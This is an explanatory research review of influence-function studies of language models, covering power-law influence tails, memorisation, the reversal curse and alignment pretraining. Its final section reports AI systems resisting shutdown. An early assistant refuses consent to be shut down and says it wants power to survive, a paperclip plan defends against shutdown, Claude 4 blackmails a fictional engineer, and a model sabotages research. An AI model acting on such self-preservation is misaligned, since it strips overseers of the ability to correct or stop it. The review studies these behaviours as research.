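Repeating the reasoning study requires a model that has an open training corpus and can calculate slopes reliably. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is a natural candidate. Researchers could reuse the published slope questions and search both its pretraining and its midtraining data. They could then continue training two copies of a checkpoint, one on data without the pages that explain slopes and the other on data without an equal amount of other mathematical text. If Ruis and colleagues are right, the first copy should get worse at slope questions with numbers that don't appear in its training data.

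## Does an answer come from a few training documents or from many?

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic found that influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Even so, they concluded that the answers they studied came from the combined effect of a great many texts, none of which mattered much on its own.

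Influence can be concentrated in a small share of the sequences searched and still come from many of them, because the search covers so many. For example, if the top 1% of 10 million sequences carry 30% of the influence, that 30% is spread over 100,000 sequences, each contributing 0.0003% of the total on average. The average sequence in the other 99% contributes about 42 times less.

### How the scores thin out

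To see how rare the highest scores are, Grosse and colleagues took the top 500 from a scan of about 5 million sequences on the 52-billion-parameter model. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores best. Under a power law, the share of these texts that score above $x$ is

$$P(\text{score}>x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins and $\alpha$ is the exponent. Raising the threshold tenfold always cuts the number of texts by the same factor, however high the threshold already is. In a bell curve, values ten times further out practically never occur. (Grosse and colleagues print the formula without the $-1$, which conflicts with their own account of which fits have infinite variance. The version here agrees with that account.)

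A lower exponent means more very high scores. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted exponents. The last one uses the rule that the top fraction $q$ of the tail holds $q^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}$ of the tail's total influence.

| Query | $\alpha$ | Tail texts scoring over ten times the cutoff | Influence held by the top 1% of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role-play about paperclips | 2.1 | 1 in 13 | 66% |
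| The refusal to be shut down | 2.28 | 1 in 19 | 37% |
| What water is composed of | 2.57 | 1 in 37 | 19% |

In a real tail of 500 texts, the top 1% is only five texts, so the actual shares could be quite different.

All three exponents are below 3, so the fitted distributions have infinite standard deviation, and longer scans keep finding higher scores. Scanning $k$ times as many texts raises the typical top score by a factor of $k^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. If the whole corpus was 80 times the size of the scan, its top score would typically be about 16 times higher than the scan's for the water query and 31 times higher for the shutdown query. A limit on the scores in Anthropic's sample therefore may not hold for its whole corpus.

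This extrapolation could easily be too high, because it assumes that the power law continues beyond the data. Grosse and colleagues compared the power law with six other distributions, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject it. But 500 points is not many, and those six did not include the lognormal, which can look like a power law over a limited range and then fall faster.

### How much one text can matter

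On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a score above 1. One more copy of a text that scores 0.1 would raise an answer's probability from 20% to 22.1%. Scores can be higher on the small model, where the post about Nickelback scored 2.57.

Grosse and colleagues argue that such scores are small compared with the information in an answer. An answer of 60 tokens, each with a probability of one half, contains about 42 nats. A text that scores 0.1 would supply 0.24% of that, and a text that scores 3 would supply only 7%. The argument is convincing for long answers, even if the scan missed the highest scores.

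Small effects from individual texts are much weaker evidence that an answer comes from many documents when the answer is short and the model already knows it. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, no text can add more than $-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$ to its log-probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. Every text will therefore have a small effect on that answer, even if the model originally learned it from just one.

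The 12% to 52% figure counts only positive influence, which can understate how concentrated the influence is. Suppose 10 texts each have an influence of +1 on an answer, while 990 irrelevant texts are split evenly between +0.05 and −0.05. The irrelevant texts cancel out, so the 10 relevant ones account for the entire net effect. If only positive scores are counted, however, the irrelevant texts contribute 24.75 and the relevant ones 10, so the top 1% appear to account for just 29%. Grosse and colleagues suspect their measure has this bias, call it "very crude" and know of no good way to correct it.

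### Memorised passages

An answer that draws on many documents could still be a copy if the documents all contain the same passage. Anthropic's researchers looked for copying by comparing numerous answers from the assistant with the texts selected by keyword. Apart from famous quotations and prompts designed to elicit memorised text, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or following the ideas of a whole paragraph.

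Influence functions might be bad at finding copied text, so the researchers also ran six famous passages through the unfiltered scan. The top texts always contained the exact passage. For the Gettysburg Address, the top text on the 52-billion-parameter model was a religious tract that quotes the speech (score 0.452). For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, it was a review of another novel (score 0.009).

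The check shows that the method finds passages that are common on the web. The method would probably miss a passage that occurs only two or three times in the corpus, because it scans about 1% of the text. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised text in subtler ways that they could not detect.

The *Anna Karenina* result also shows that a low top score is no evidence against memorisation. The model has clearly memorised the line, yet one more copy of the top text would make the line only 0.9% more likely. Anthropic's evidence that ordinary answers are not copies comes from reading the texts, and the number of influential documents adds little. It would help to group near-identical texts before measuring how concentrated the influence is, because a thousand reviews that quote Tolstoy would then count as one source.

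### Evidence from Pythia and OLMo

Chen and colleagues, who scored training text for its effect on induction heads in Pythia, also found a power law. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to 50% of the positive influence. If the same curve held over the whole distribution, the top 1% would account for up to 25%, well within Anthropic's range. This is encouraging, but the models are tiny and the scores measure influence on part of the network rather than on an answer.

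Their retraining experiments are better evidence that many texts contribute. When they randomly blocked learning from 95% of the samples during the period in which induction heads form, the heads still grew noticeably stronger. High-scoring samples occurred evenly throughout the stretch of training, and samples from earlier or later steps could replace those from the critical period. Induction heads are a favourable case for finding many sources, though, because almost any text with repetition helps to form them. A rare fact has far fewer possible sources. Sindlinger and colleagues checked a benchmark of 7,731 facts against their 5.6-billion-token corpus and found only 601 whose two names appeared together more than ten times.

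*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a different kind of experiment, which added chosen documents to the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The added documents left a detectable trace, most of which survived the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The trace was faint, and by the end a measure of exposure ranked an added document above an omitted one about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Documents that had not been added also gained, most of all in the domain that received 90% of the added text. Some of what the model learns from a document evidently carries over to similar documents, which makes it harder to credit an answer to any one of them.

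### How much output repeats the training data

When a training corpus is open, researchers can search it directly for text a model has copied. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) did this in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for Comma (a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text) and for a version of Comma trained further in Danish. They checked outputs of up to 256 tokens against the complete training corpora, about 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The table gives the share of outputs with a word-for-word match of at least 50 tokens, as a range over four pairings of model and corpus.

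| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data but absent from it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for Olmo 3. Most of the long matches inspected in that setting were code and coding exercises, and the passages Olmo 3 copied typically occurred dozens of times in its corpus. However, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long match with a passage that occurs only once in its training data, so a single document is probably the source.

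Anthropic's queries were mostly questions and requests, so the first two rows are the closest comparison. They are consistent with Anthropic's finding that copying is rare, and they suggest why its researchers might have seen none. If 1% of answers contained a copied passage, someone who read 50 answers would have about a 60% chance of finding none.

The comparison is limited because Barmina and colleagues tested only pretrained models, whereas Anthropic's answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, and because Barmina and colleagues' search does not detect paraphrases. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use because it has OLMo 2 answer moral questions in several languages. Word-for-word overlap with the training data was low in every language, and most of it was in the reasoning, not the final judgement. The low overlap is useful evidence, but final judgements are usually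 too short to contain a long match.

### Why a match is not an influence score

A word-for-word match shows that a string is in the corpus, but it doesn't measure the string's influence on the model. A licence notice that occurs 10,000 times will match exactly, but another copy would hardly affect a model that has already memorised it. Conversely, the satire about Brexit had one of the higher influence scores for the Justin Bieber parody without sharing its wording.

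*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) warns users of its matching tool not to read the results as causes of an output, or even as support for it. In a test on 98 conversations, a language model judged only 63% of the top-listed documents relevant to the conversation, although all of them contained a distinctive string from the answer.

Low rates of copying show that language models don't answer by pasting together long passages from their training data, but the ideas in an answer could still come from ten documents or ten million.

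### Could the method produce the pattern by itself?

Anthropic's claim that ordinary answers draw on many texts has better support than its claim that larger models learn from more abstractly related text. Outside researchers have supported the first claim with retraining experiments on Pythia and exact searches of open corpora, two methods with different weaknesses. The power law has much weaker support because Chen and colleagues also used EK-FAC, so any distortion in that method could appear in both studies.

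Gradient size may distort the scores. Anthropic did not normalise them, so a few texts with very large gradients could produce a long tail for any query.

The exponents provide a rough check on whether gradient size alone produced the tail. If it did, the same texts would rank highest for every query, and the exponents would be about equal. With 500 scores, the standard error of a fitted exponent is about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{500}$, or between 0.05 and 0.07 here. Anthropic's three exponents differ by up to 0.47, far more than chance would explain. The query therefore affects the shape of the tail, although gradient size may still contribute to it.

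Damping could also affect the length of the tail. At Anthropic's setting, a perfectly flat direction responds 11 times as strongly as a direction of average curvature, so texts that push the model in flat directions can get very high scores. With less damping, this ratio would be larger and the tail probably longer. Recomputing the exponents on Pythia at several damping values would test this and take little compute.

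A better test would use a method with different weaknesses from EK-FAC's, such as MAGIC, which Lee and colleagues found accurate over short stretches of training. Researchers could use both methods to score every block of text in such a stretch for the same queries, then compare the tails of the two score distributions. If MAGIC's scores also followed a power law with similar exponents, EK-FAC could not be the cause of the power law. This would settle the question only for small models and short stretches of training, where other texts have had little time to reinforce or overwrite the effect of each one.

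## Does a model learn a fact only in the order it was written?

Anthropic's influence scores suggest that a model learns a fact mostly in the order it was written. Grosse and colleagues looked at the most influential texts for the query "The first President of the United States was", with "George Washington" as the completion. These texts consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed by the name. For the larger models, the wording of the phrase varied a good deal, but it still came before the name.

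That pattern could just reflect how people write. The researchers therefore wrote their own training sentences and computed the influence each would have. They used invented facts so that the model had to learn a new association. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed by "Zorald Pfaff". In the other, a substance called gleem was composed of "hydrogenium and oxium". Tests with real facts gave similar results.

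| Training sentence about Astrobia | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the description still before the name | Stays high |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Falls |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Name before the description | Falls sharply |
| Name first, description deleted | Same as the row above |

A reversed sentence such as "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" still had a little influence, but deleting everything about the presidency from it did not change that influence. The influence therefore seems to come from the name alone, since seeing the name once more makes it slightly more likely in any context. The gleem sentences showed the same pattern.

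The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translates an English paragraph into Mandarin, the 100 most influential texts were mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first reduced influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, influence falls by less, from 0.116 to 0.030. However, a Mandarin-only text scores 0.020, so the part that depends on the pairing falls nearly tenfold, from about 0.096 to 0.010.

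### A possible mechanism

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer processes the words it has already seen from the bottom layers upwards and works out the exact next word in the top layers. On this account, when the model trains on "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers handle the name and the upper layers learn to predict the description. A query that gives the description and asks for the name needs the lower layers to handle the description and the upper layers to predict the name. Since the layers have separate weights, an update to one does not change the other.

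The structure of the gradients leads to the same prediction, since the match between two tokens is the similarity of their inputs times the similarity of their output gradients. Just before the name in the query, the input describes the first president and the output gradient favours "George". A training sentence in the same order matches on both, so the product might be 1 × 1 = 1. In a reversed sentence, the model predicts "George" before it has read anything about presidents, so the product might be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. When it then predicts the description, neither the input nor the output gradient matches, so the total stays at 0.1. The description therefore makes no difference, which agrees with Anthropic's test.

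The researchers warn that a model might still learn to reverse facts through larger changes during training, which the scores would miss. The scores also leave out the token embeddings. Some models use the same embeddings to read words and to predict them, and this sharing could carry information between the two directions of a fact.

### Fine-tuning on invented people

In September 2023, a month after Anthropic's study, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the same limitation in *The Reversal Curse* without using influence scores. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first, some always had the description first, and others appeared in both orders to show the model that such statements can be reversed. Each of the three groups had 30 facts, with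 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used. The table gives the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter model on new prompts.

| Order in the training data | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because it is harder to reproduce a description exactly than a name.

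Checking only for exact answers could miss a weak association, so the team also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. Changing other training settings, using a dataset of 40,000 documents and switching to Llama-1 did not improve the results either.

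They then asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child for 33% of those pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. A figure caption in the paper gives 28%. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked for the name of her son.

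The celebrity test is weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data stated each fact in each order. They also kept only the pairs that GPT-4 had got right in one direction, which exaggerates the gap between the two directions. A parent's name is usually much rarer than the celebrity's, so the model may have learned little about the parent in any order. Privacy training might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than at naming the celebrity.

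### Training from scratch

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model that has already been pretrained, so it can't show whether a model would learn to reverse facts during pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested this by training small models from scratch on synthetic biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography began with the person's name, followed by facts such as the birth date, university and employer. For half of the people, the researchers also trained the models to answer reverse questions, such as who was born on a certain date. They then tested the models on reverse questions about the other half.

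Accuracy was near zero, even when a question listed all of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. There were 400 possible first names, so random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time. Writing five versions of each biography with the sentences shuffled did not help, and neither did training larger models on biographies of millions of people. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name.

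These results partly address Anthropic's warning because they come from complete training runs, which include any nonlinear learning. But synthetic biographies are much simpler than web text and might do less to teach a model to reverse facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time.

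### When the effect weakens

Paraphrasing a fact doesn't help a model recall it in reverse if every paraphrase keeps the original order, but stating it in the other order does. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

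Golovneva and colleagues explain why trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't solve the problem. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few items are very common and most are rare. Suppose one in ten mentions of a fact puts the description first. A fact with 100 mentions will almost certainly appear in both orders, but a fact with five mentions has a 59% chance of appearing in only one, so tests on famous facts can miss the effect.

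The limitation also disappears when the fact is in the prompt. In Berglund and colleagues' test of this, all four sizes of GPT-3 reversed the statements with at least 96% accuracy. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which then chose the right name almost every time. When fine-tuned on the data instead, the same model gave almost no correct answers. When they had a model write out inferences from the data, including reversals, and added these to the fine-tuning set, accuracy rose to about the level of the in-prompt test.

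Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception. Fine-tuning on an invented hierarchy of categories and properties produced some reversal, though less than putting the text in the prompt. They suggest that a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can use these related facts to associate eagles with birds without reversing the first statement. Much real-world knowledge has this structure, so tests on isolated facts probably overstate how often the limitation matters in practice.

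### Which word the model has to predict

The order in which a fact was written matters less for models that learn by filling in blanks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which was trained partly this way, and 0% for Llama. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for the reason in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They fine-tuned BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which predicts the next word. For Gemma, they gave each sentence first with some words blanked out and then in full.

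On the fictitious celebrities, BERT reversed 86.4% of the held-out facts and Gemma 45.0%. Both rates fell to 0% when the researchers never blanked out the name. Blanking the name makes the model predict it from the description, which ordinary training on a name-first sentence never does. Gemma's blanked copy puts the description before the name, so the method in effect reverses the order. Whether a model can reverse a fact depends on which words it has to predict from which others, and in ordinary training the order of the text determines that.

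Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with certain other facts. This suggests that the models stored the two directions separately even after learning both. The finding fits Anthropic's idea of separate storage, but doesn't show that the two directions are stored in the lower and upper layers.

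Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order, also do better at recalling facts in reverse order. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that these models can store the link between two words in shared parameters and use position only to direct attention, so a link learned in one order is available in the other. The improvement is partial, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which reversal failures remain.

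### Can next-word training ever produce reversal?

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show that it can, without any reversed facts. Their theory covers a one-layer model in which a single matrix links the names it reads to the names it predicts. For Alice (A) and her husband Bob (B), leaving aside the words for the relation, the matrix is

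$$W=\begin{pmatrix} w_{A\to A} & w_{B\to A}\\ w_{A\to B} & w_{B\to B}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires $w_{A\to B}$ to be large, say 1. Many matrices satisfy this, and earlier work proved that gradient descent in this model tends towards the one with the smallest sum of singular values, a measure of a matrix's size. If $w_{B\to A}=x$ and all the remaining entries are zero, the sum is $1+|x|$. This is smallest when $x=0$, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife.

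Now add sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These make the diagonal entries 1 as well:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum is now about 2.24 at $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x=1$. The simplest matrix that fits the data therefore contains the reversed fact.

Real models followed the theory only in part. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 100 invented couples, and adding the extra sentences raised its accuracy on reversed questions from zero to about 50%. The result depended on details that the theory leaves out. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, but "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't. Accuracy was near 100% when each name was one token long and about 10% when it was three. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

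Models that reason before they answer can sometimes reverse a fact they learned in only one direction. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its knowledge in a written chain of thought. It did better on pure reversals than models without such reasoning by proposing candidate answers and checking each one. To work out who directed a film, for example, a model can list possible directors and recall what each of them made, which uses only the forward direction. The checking was unreliable, and accuracy stayed well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. A correct reversed answer from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it stored the fact in both directions.

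### Why outsiders could check this conclusion

The effect of word order is the Anthropic finding that outsiders can test most easily, because it predicts how a model will behave, not just a pattern in influence scores. Researchers can invent the facts, so they know the model has not seen them before, and they need only an API that allows fine-tuning, not the pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues spent about $100 on OpenAI's API for the GPT-3 experiment. The gap between 96.7% and 0.1% is also large enough to detect in noisy results, unlike the effect of removing a single document.

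Fine-tuning is also close to what an influence score estimates, because it gives a finished model a little more training on chosen texts. So fine-tuning experiments in which models fail to reverse facts are a fair test of Anthropic's prediction, even if the scores provide little information about how the model first learned its facts.

The translation result has had less testing. Berglund and colleagues cite it as supporting evidence, but their own experiments used names, descriptions, and short questions and answers. Models have usually practised translation in both directions, so it may behave differently from an isolated fact. Researchers could fine-tune copies of an open-weight model on English sentences followed by Mandarin, on the same pairs reversed, and on the Mandarin alone, then measure how much each copy improves at translating into Mandarin. If Anthropic is right, the reversed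 pairs should help little more than the Mandarin alone.

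## Do statements about self-preservation come from stories about AI?

Three of Anthropic's queries are answers in which an early version of its assistant talked about resisting shutdown or gaining power. In one, a user says an experiment is over and asks whether the assistant consents to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it enjoys "living and learning". In another, a user tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent with a goal and asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips. The plan includes defending the factory against shutdown and continuing until resources run out. In the third, a user asks about the assistant's goals, and it answers that it wants resources and power so that it can survive. According to Grosse and colleagues, the assistant gave such answers in many situations, though it often added that they were unrealistic or unethical.

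| Query | Texts shown for 810 million parameters | Texts shown for 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to being shut down | A history of Anglican bishops in America; a report on an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing" | A novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay; a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert |
| Paperclips | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times | An essay on an AI that hides its abilities until humans can't stop it |
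| Goals | Tips for a Minecraft server, including a game about gathering resources and surviving | An article on a coffee-fetching robot that disables its own off switch |

The small model's top texts had little in common with its answers beyond shared words. For the large model, the top texts for the paperclips and goals queries were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Many of those for the paperclips query discussed the "paperclip maximiser", an old thought experiment about a machine that maximises paperclip production at humanity's expense. The top texts for the shutdown query were largely science fiction about AIs that behave like living things and often want to survive.

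Some of the high-scoring passages were not about AI. One was about a man in the desert, and the top result of a keyword-filtered search for the same query was a comic dialogue between the organs of a chronically ill person. If the scores are right, the model's refusal to be shut down draws on writing about the wish to go on living in general, not only on stories about machines.

### Imitation or planning?

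Grosse and colleagues describe a range of possible explanations for these answers. The model might be stitching together phrases from its training data without regard to their meaning. At the other extreme, it might be simulating a character in psychological detail, or planning how to achieve the character's goals. Between these, it might have learned how certain kinds of character tend to behave, but not why.

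The researchers favour the explanation that the model imitates its training data at a high level of abstraction. The model is unlikely to have simply stitched together existing sentences, because their keyword search was well suited to finding near-identical sentences and found none. The influential texts depict or describe similar behaviour, and the researchers saw none about complex plans.

Grosse and colleagues call this only weak evidence against planning. A model could have learned to plan from many texts, none of which would rank near the top. Ruis and colleagues did find that the top texts for slope questions included pages explaining slopes, so influence scores can detect a procedure that a single page explains. But few pages are likely to explain that a factory must stay open to keep making paperclips, because people take this for granted. Grosse and colleagues prefer imitation mainly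 because it is the simpler explanation.

The paperclips query is also a poor test of what the assistant would do unprompted, since the user asked it to play the part.

A further problem is that the scores may reflect the subject of an answer more than the choice it makes. A story about Hal probably makes any conversation about switching off a computer more likely, including one in which the computer agrees. To isolate the choice, one could score the difference between two answers:

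$$f=\log p(\text{refusal})-\log p(\text{consent}).$$

The influence formula is linear in the gradient of $f$, so a text's influence on this difference is its influence on the refusal minus its influence on the consent. If the Hal passage scored 0.10 for the refusal and 0.09 for the consent, its influence on the choice between them would be only 0.01. Grosse and colleagues report scores only for the refusal.

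The scores describe only pretrained models, so they also can't show whether fine-tuning encouraged such answers in the larger assistant that wrote them or merely failed to prevent them.

### Removing and adding text about AI

With open data, researchers can change the training text about AI, retrain, and see whether the model behaves differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They pretrained on 500 billion tokens of public web text, then added a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. One full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

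For one model, a blocklist removed documents that discuss AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. These made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeats of the remaining ones filled the gap. Other models trained on the unfiltered web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AIs behave well in one set of these documents and badly in the other. The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

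The team then tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation, such as designing one's own successor, and offers two actions. The misaligned action is the one the developers would not want, but it always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents covered the scenarios in these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

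The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Late" means that the team added the documents only at the end of training, in an extra billion tokens, half of which were synthetic.

| Training text | Pretrained, article questions | Pretrained, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
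| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Badly behaved AIs added late | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AIs added late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

The second row is the most relevant to Anthropic's inference because it concerns text written by people. Removing that text lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Ordinary writing about AI therefore seems to make a pretrained model somewhat more likely to make the choices a fictional rogue AI would make.

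Some of that gap could come from the test format. The test showed each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text had the strongest preference for one position. But with most prompt formats, the models chose the first option 40% to 60% of the time. A bias of that size would raise a true rate of 31% to only about 35%, so it can't explain the whole gap.

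A larger uncertainty is that the team trained each version only once, because of the cost. The paper's error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The drop from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% with badly behaved AIs added throughout could be, particularly as the textbook questions showed no such rise.

The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of stories. The blocklist removed news, technical papers and safety essays along with novels, and nobody retrained the model with only the fiction removed. Tice and colleagues did test the effect of adding fiction. One set had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than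 the scenario documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, while the scenario documents are entirely about how an AI behaves. The scenario documents were also much closer to the test questions, which may be the main reason they did better.

### Does the effect survive later training?

Before release, developers put a pretrained model through post-training, which combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training on rewards). Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

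The benefit of removing text about AI shrank from 14 points to 4. It was larger, between 6 and 10 points, when the prompt also told the model that it was an AI assistant. Adding text about well-behaved AIs still helped a good deal. But the model exposed to text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, removing all stories about badly behaved AIs could be counterproductive.

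On the same questions, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, and its predecessor did so 17.3% of the time. Ai2 trained both before the synthetic documents existed. Ordinary training can therefore give about as low a score as adding half a billion tokens about well-behaved AIs, although these models differ from Tice and colleagues' in many other ways.

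Pretraining may still have effects that post-training hides. According to the team's online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, models drifted back towards their midtraining rates of misaligned choices when the researchers fine-tuned them further on harmless data. Some of the effect of post-training was apparently easy to undo.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same synthetic documents on a stronger model. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy got neither set of documents. All three then learned maths, coding and reasoning through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

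On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On seven tests of behaviour in conversation, the models trained on the two sets of documents mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, writing code or handling files, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers think that documents about AI safety may simply make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AIs in them behave.

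One of the exceptions is a self-preservation scenario that pushes the model toward blackmailing someone who threatens to replace it. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better on it than the model trained on text about badly behaved ones. This scenario was also the only conversational test on which scores did not improve during reinforcement learning. One scenario is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but stories about AI would be most likely to matter in a case like this.

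Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to override the effect of training on such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

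Changing 164 of those examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter cut this to 13%, but the model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

The experiment involved an invented shipping firm, which is very different from a machine that fears being switched off. But it suggests that pretraining text matters more when the fine-tuning examples leave the motive open. The text had a strong effect in that case, and a weak one when even a few examples settled the motive.

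### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The Next Web (2026) summarised the claim as Claude doing what had been predicted in stories.

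In Anthropic's technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more careful. They considered three possible causes: that the safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, that other training had encouraged it, or that the safety training had a gap. They settled on the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

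The evidence has two main parts. First, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario, about sabotaging research, when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had partly changed how the model plays the character called Claude, and had less effect on how it plays AIs in general. Second, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after further training on a large set of synthetic documents. The set combined documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow) with stories about admirable AIs that did not involve blackmail.

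This is good evidence that pretraining-style text can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show that science fiction caused it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories and did not remove bad ones. Another remedy used no stories. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three scenarios.

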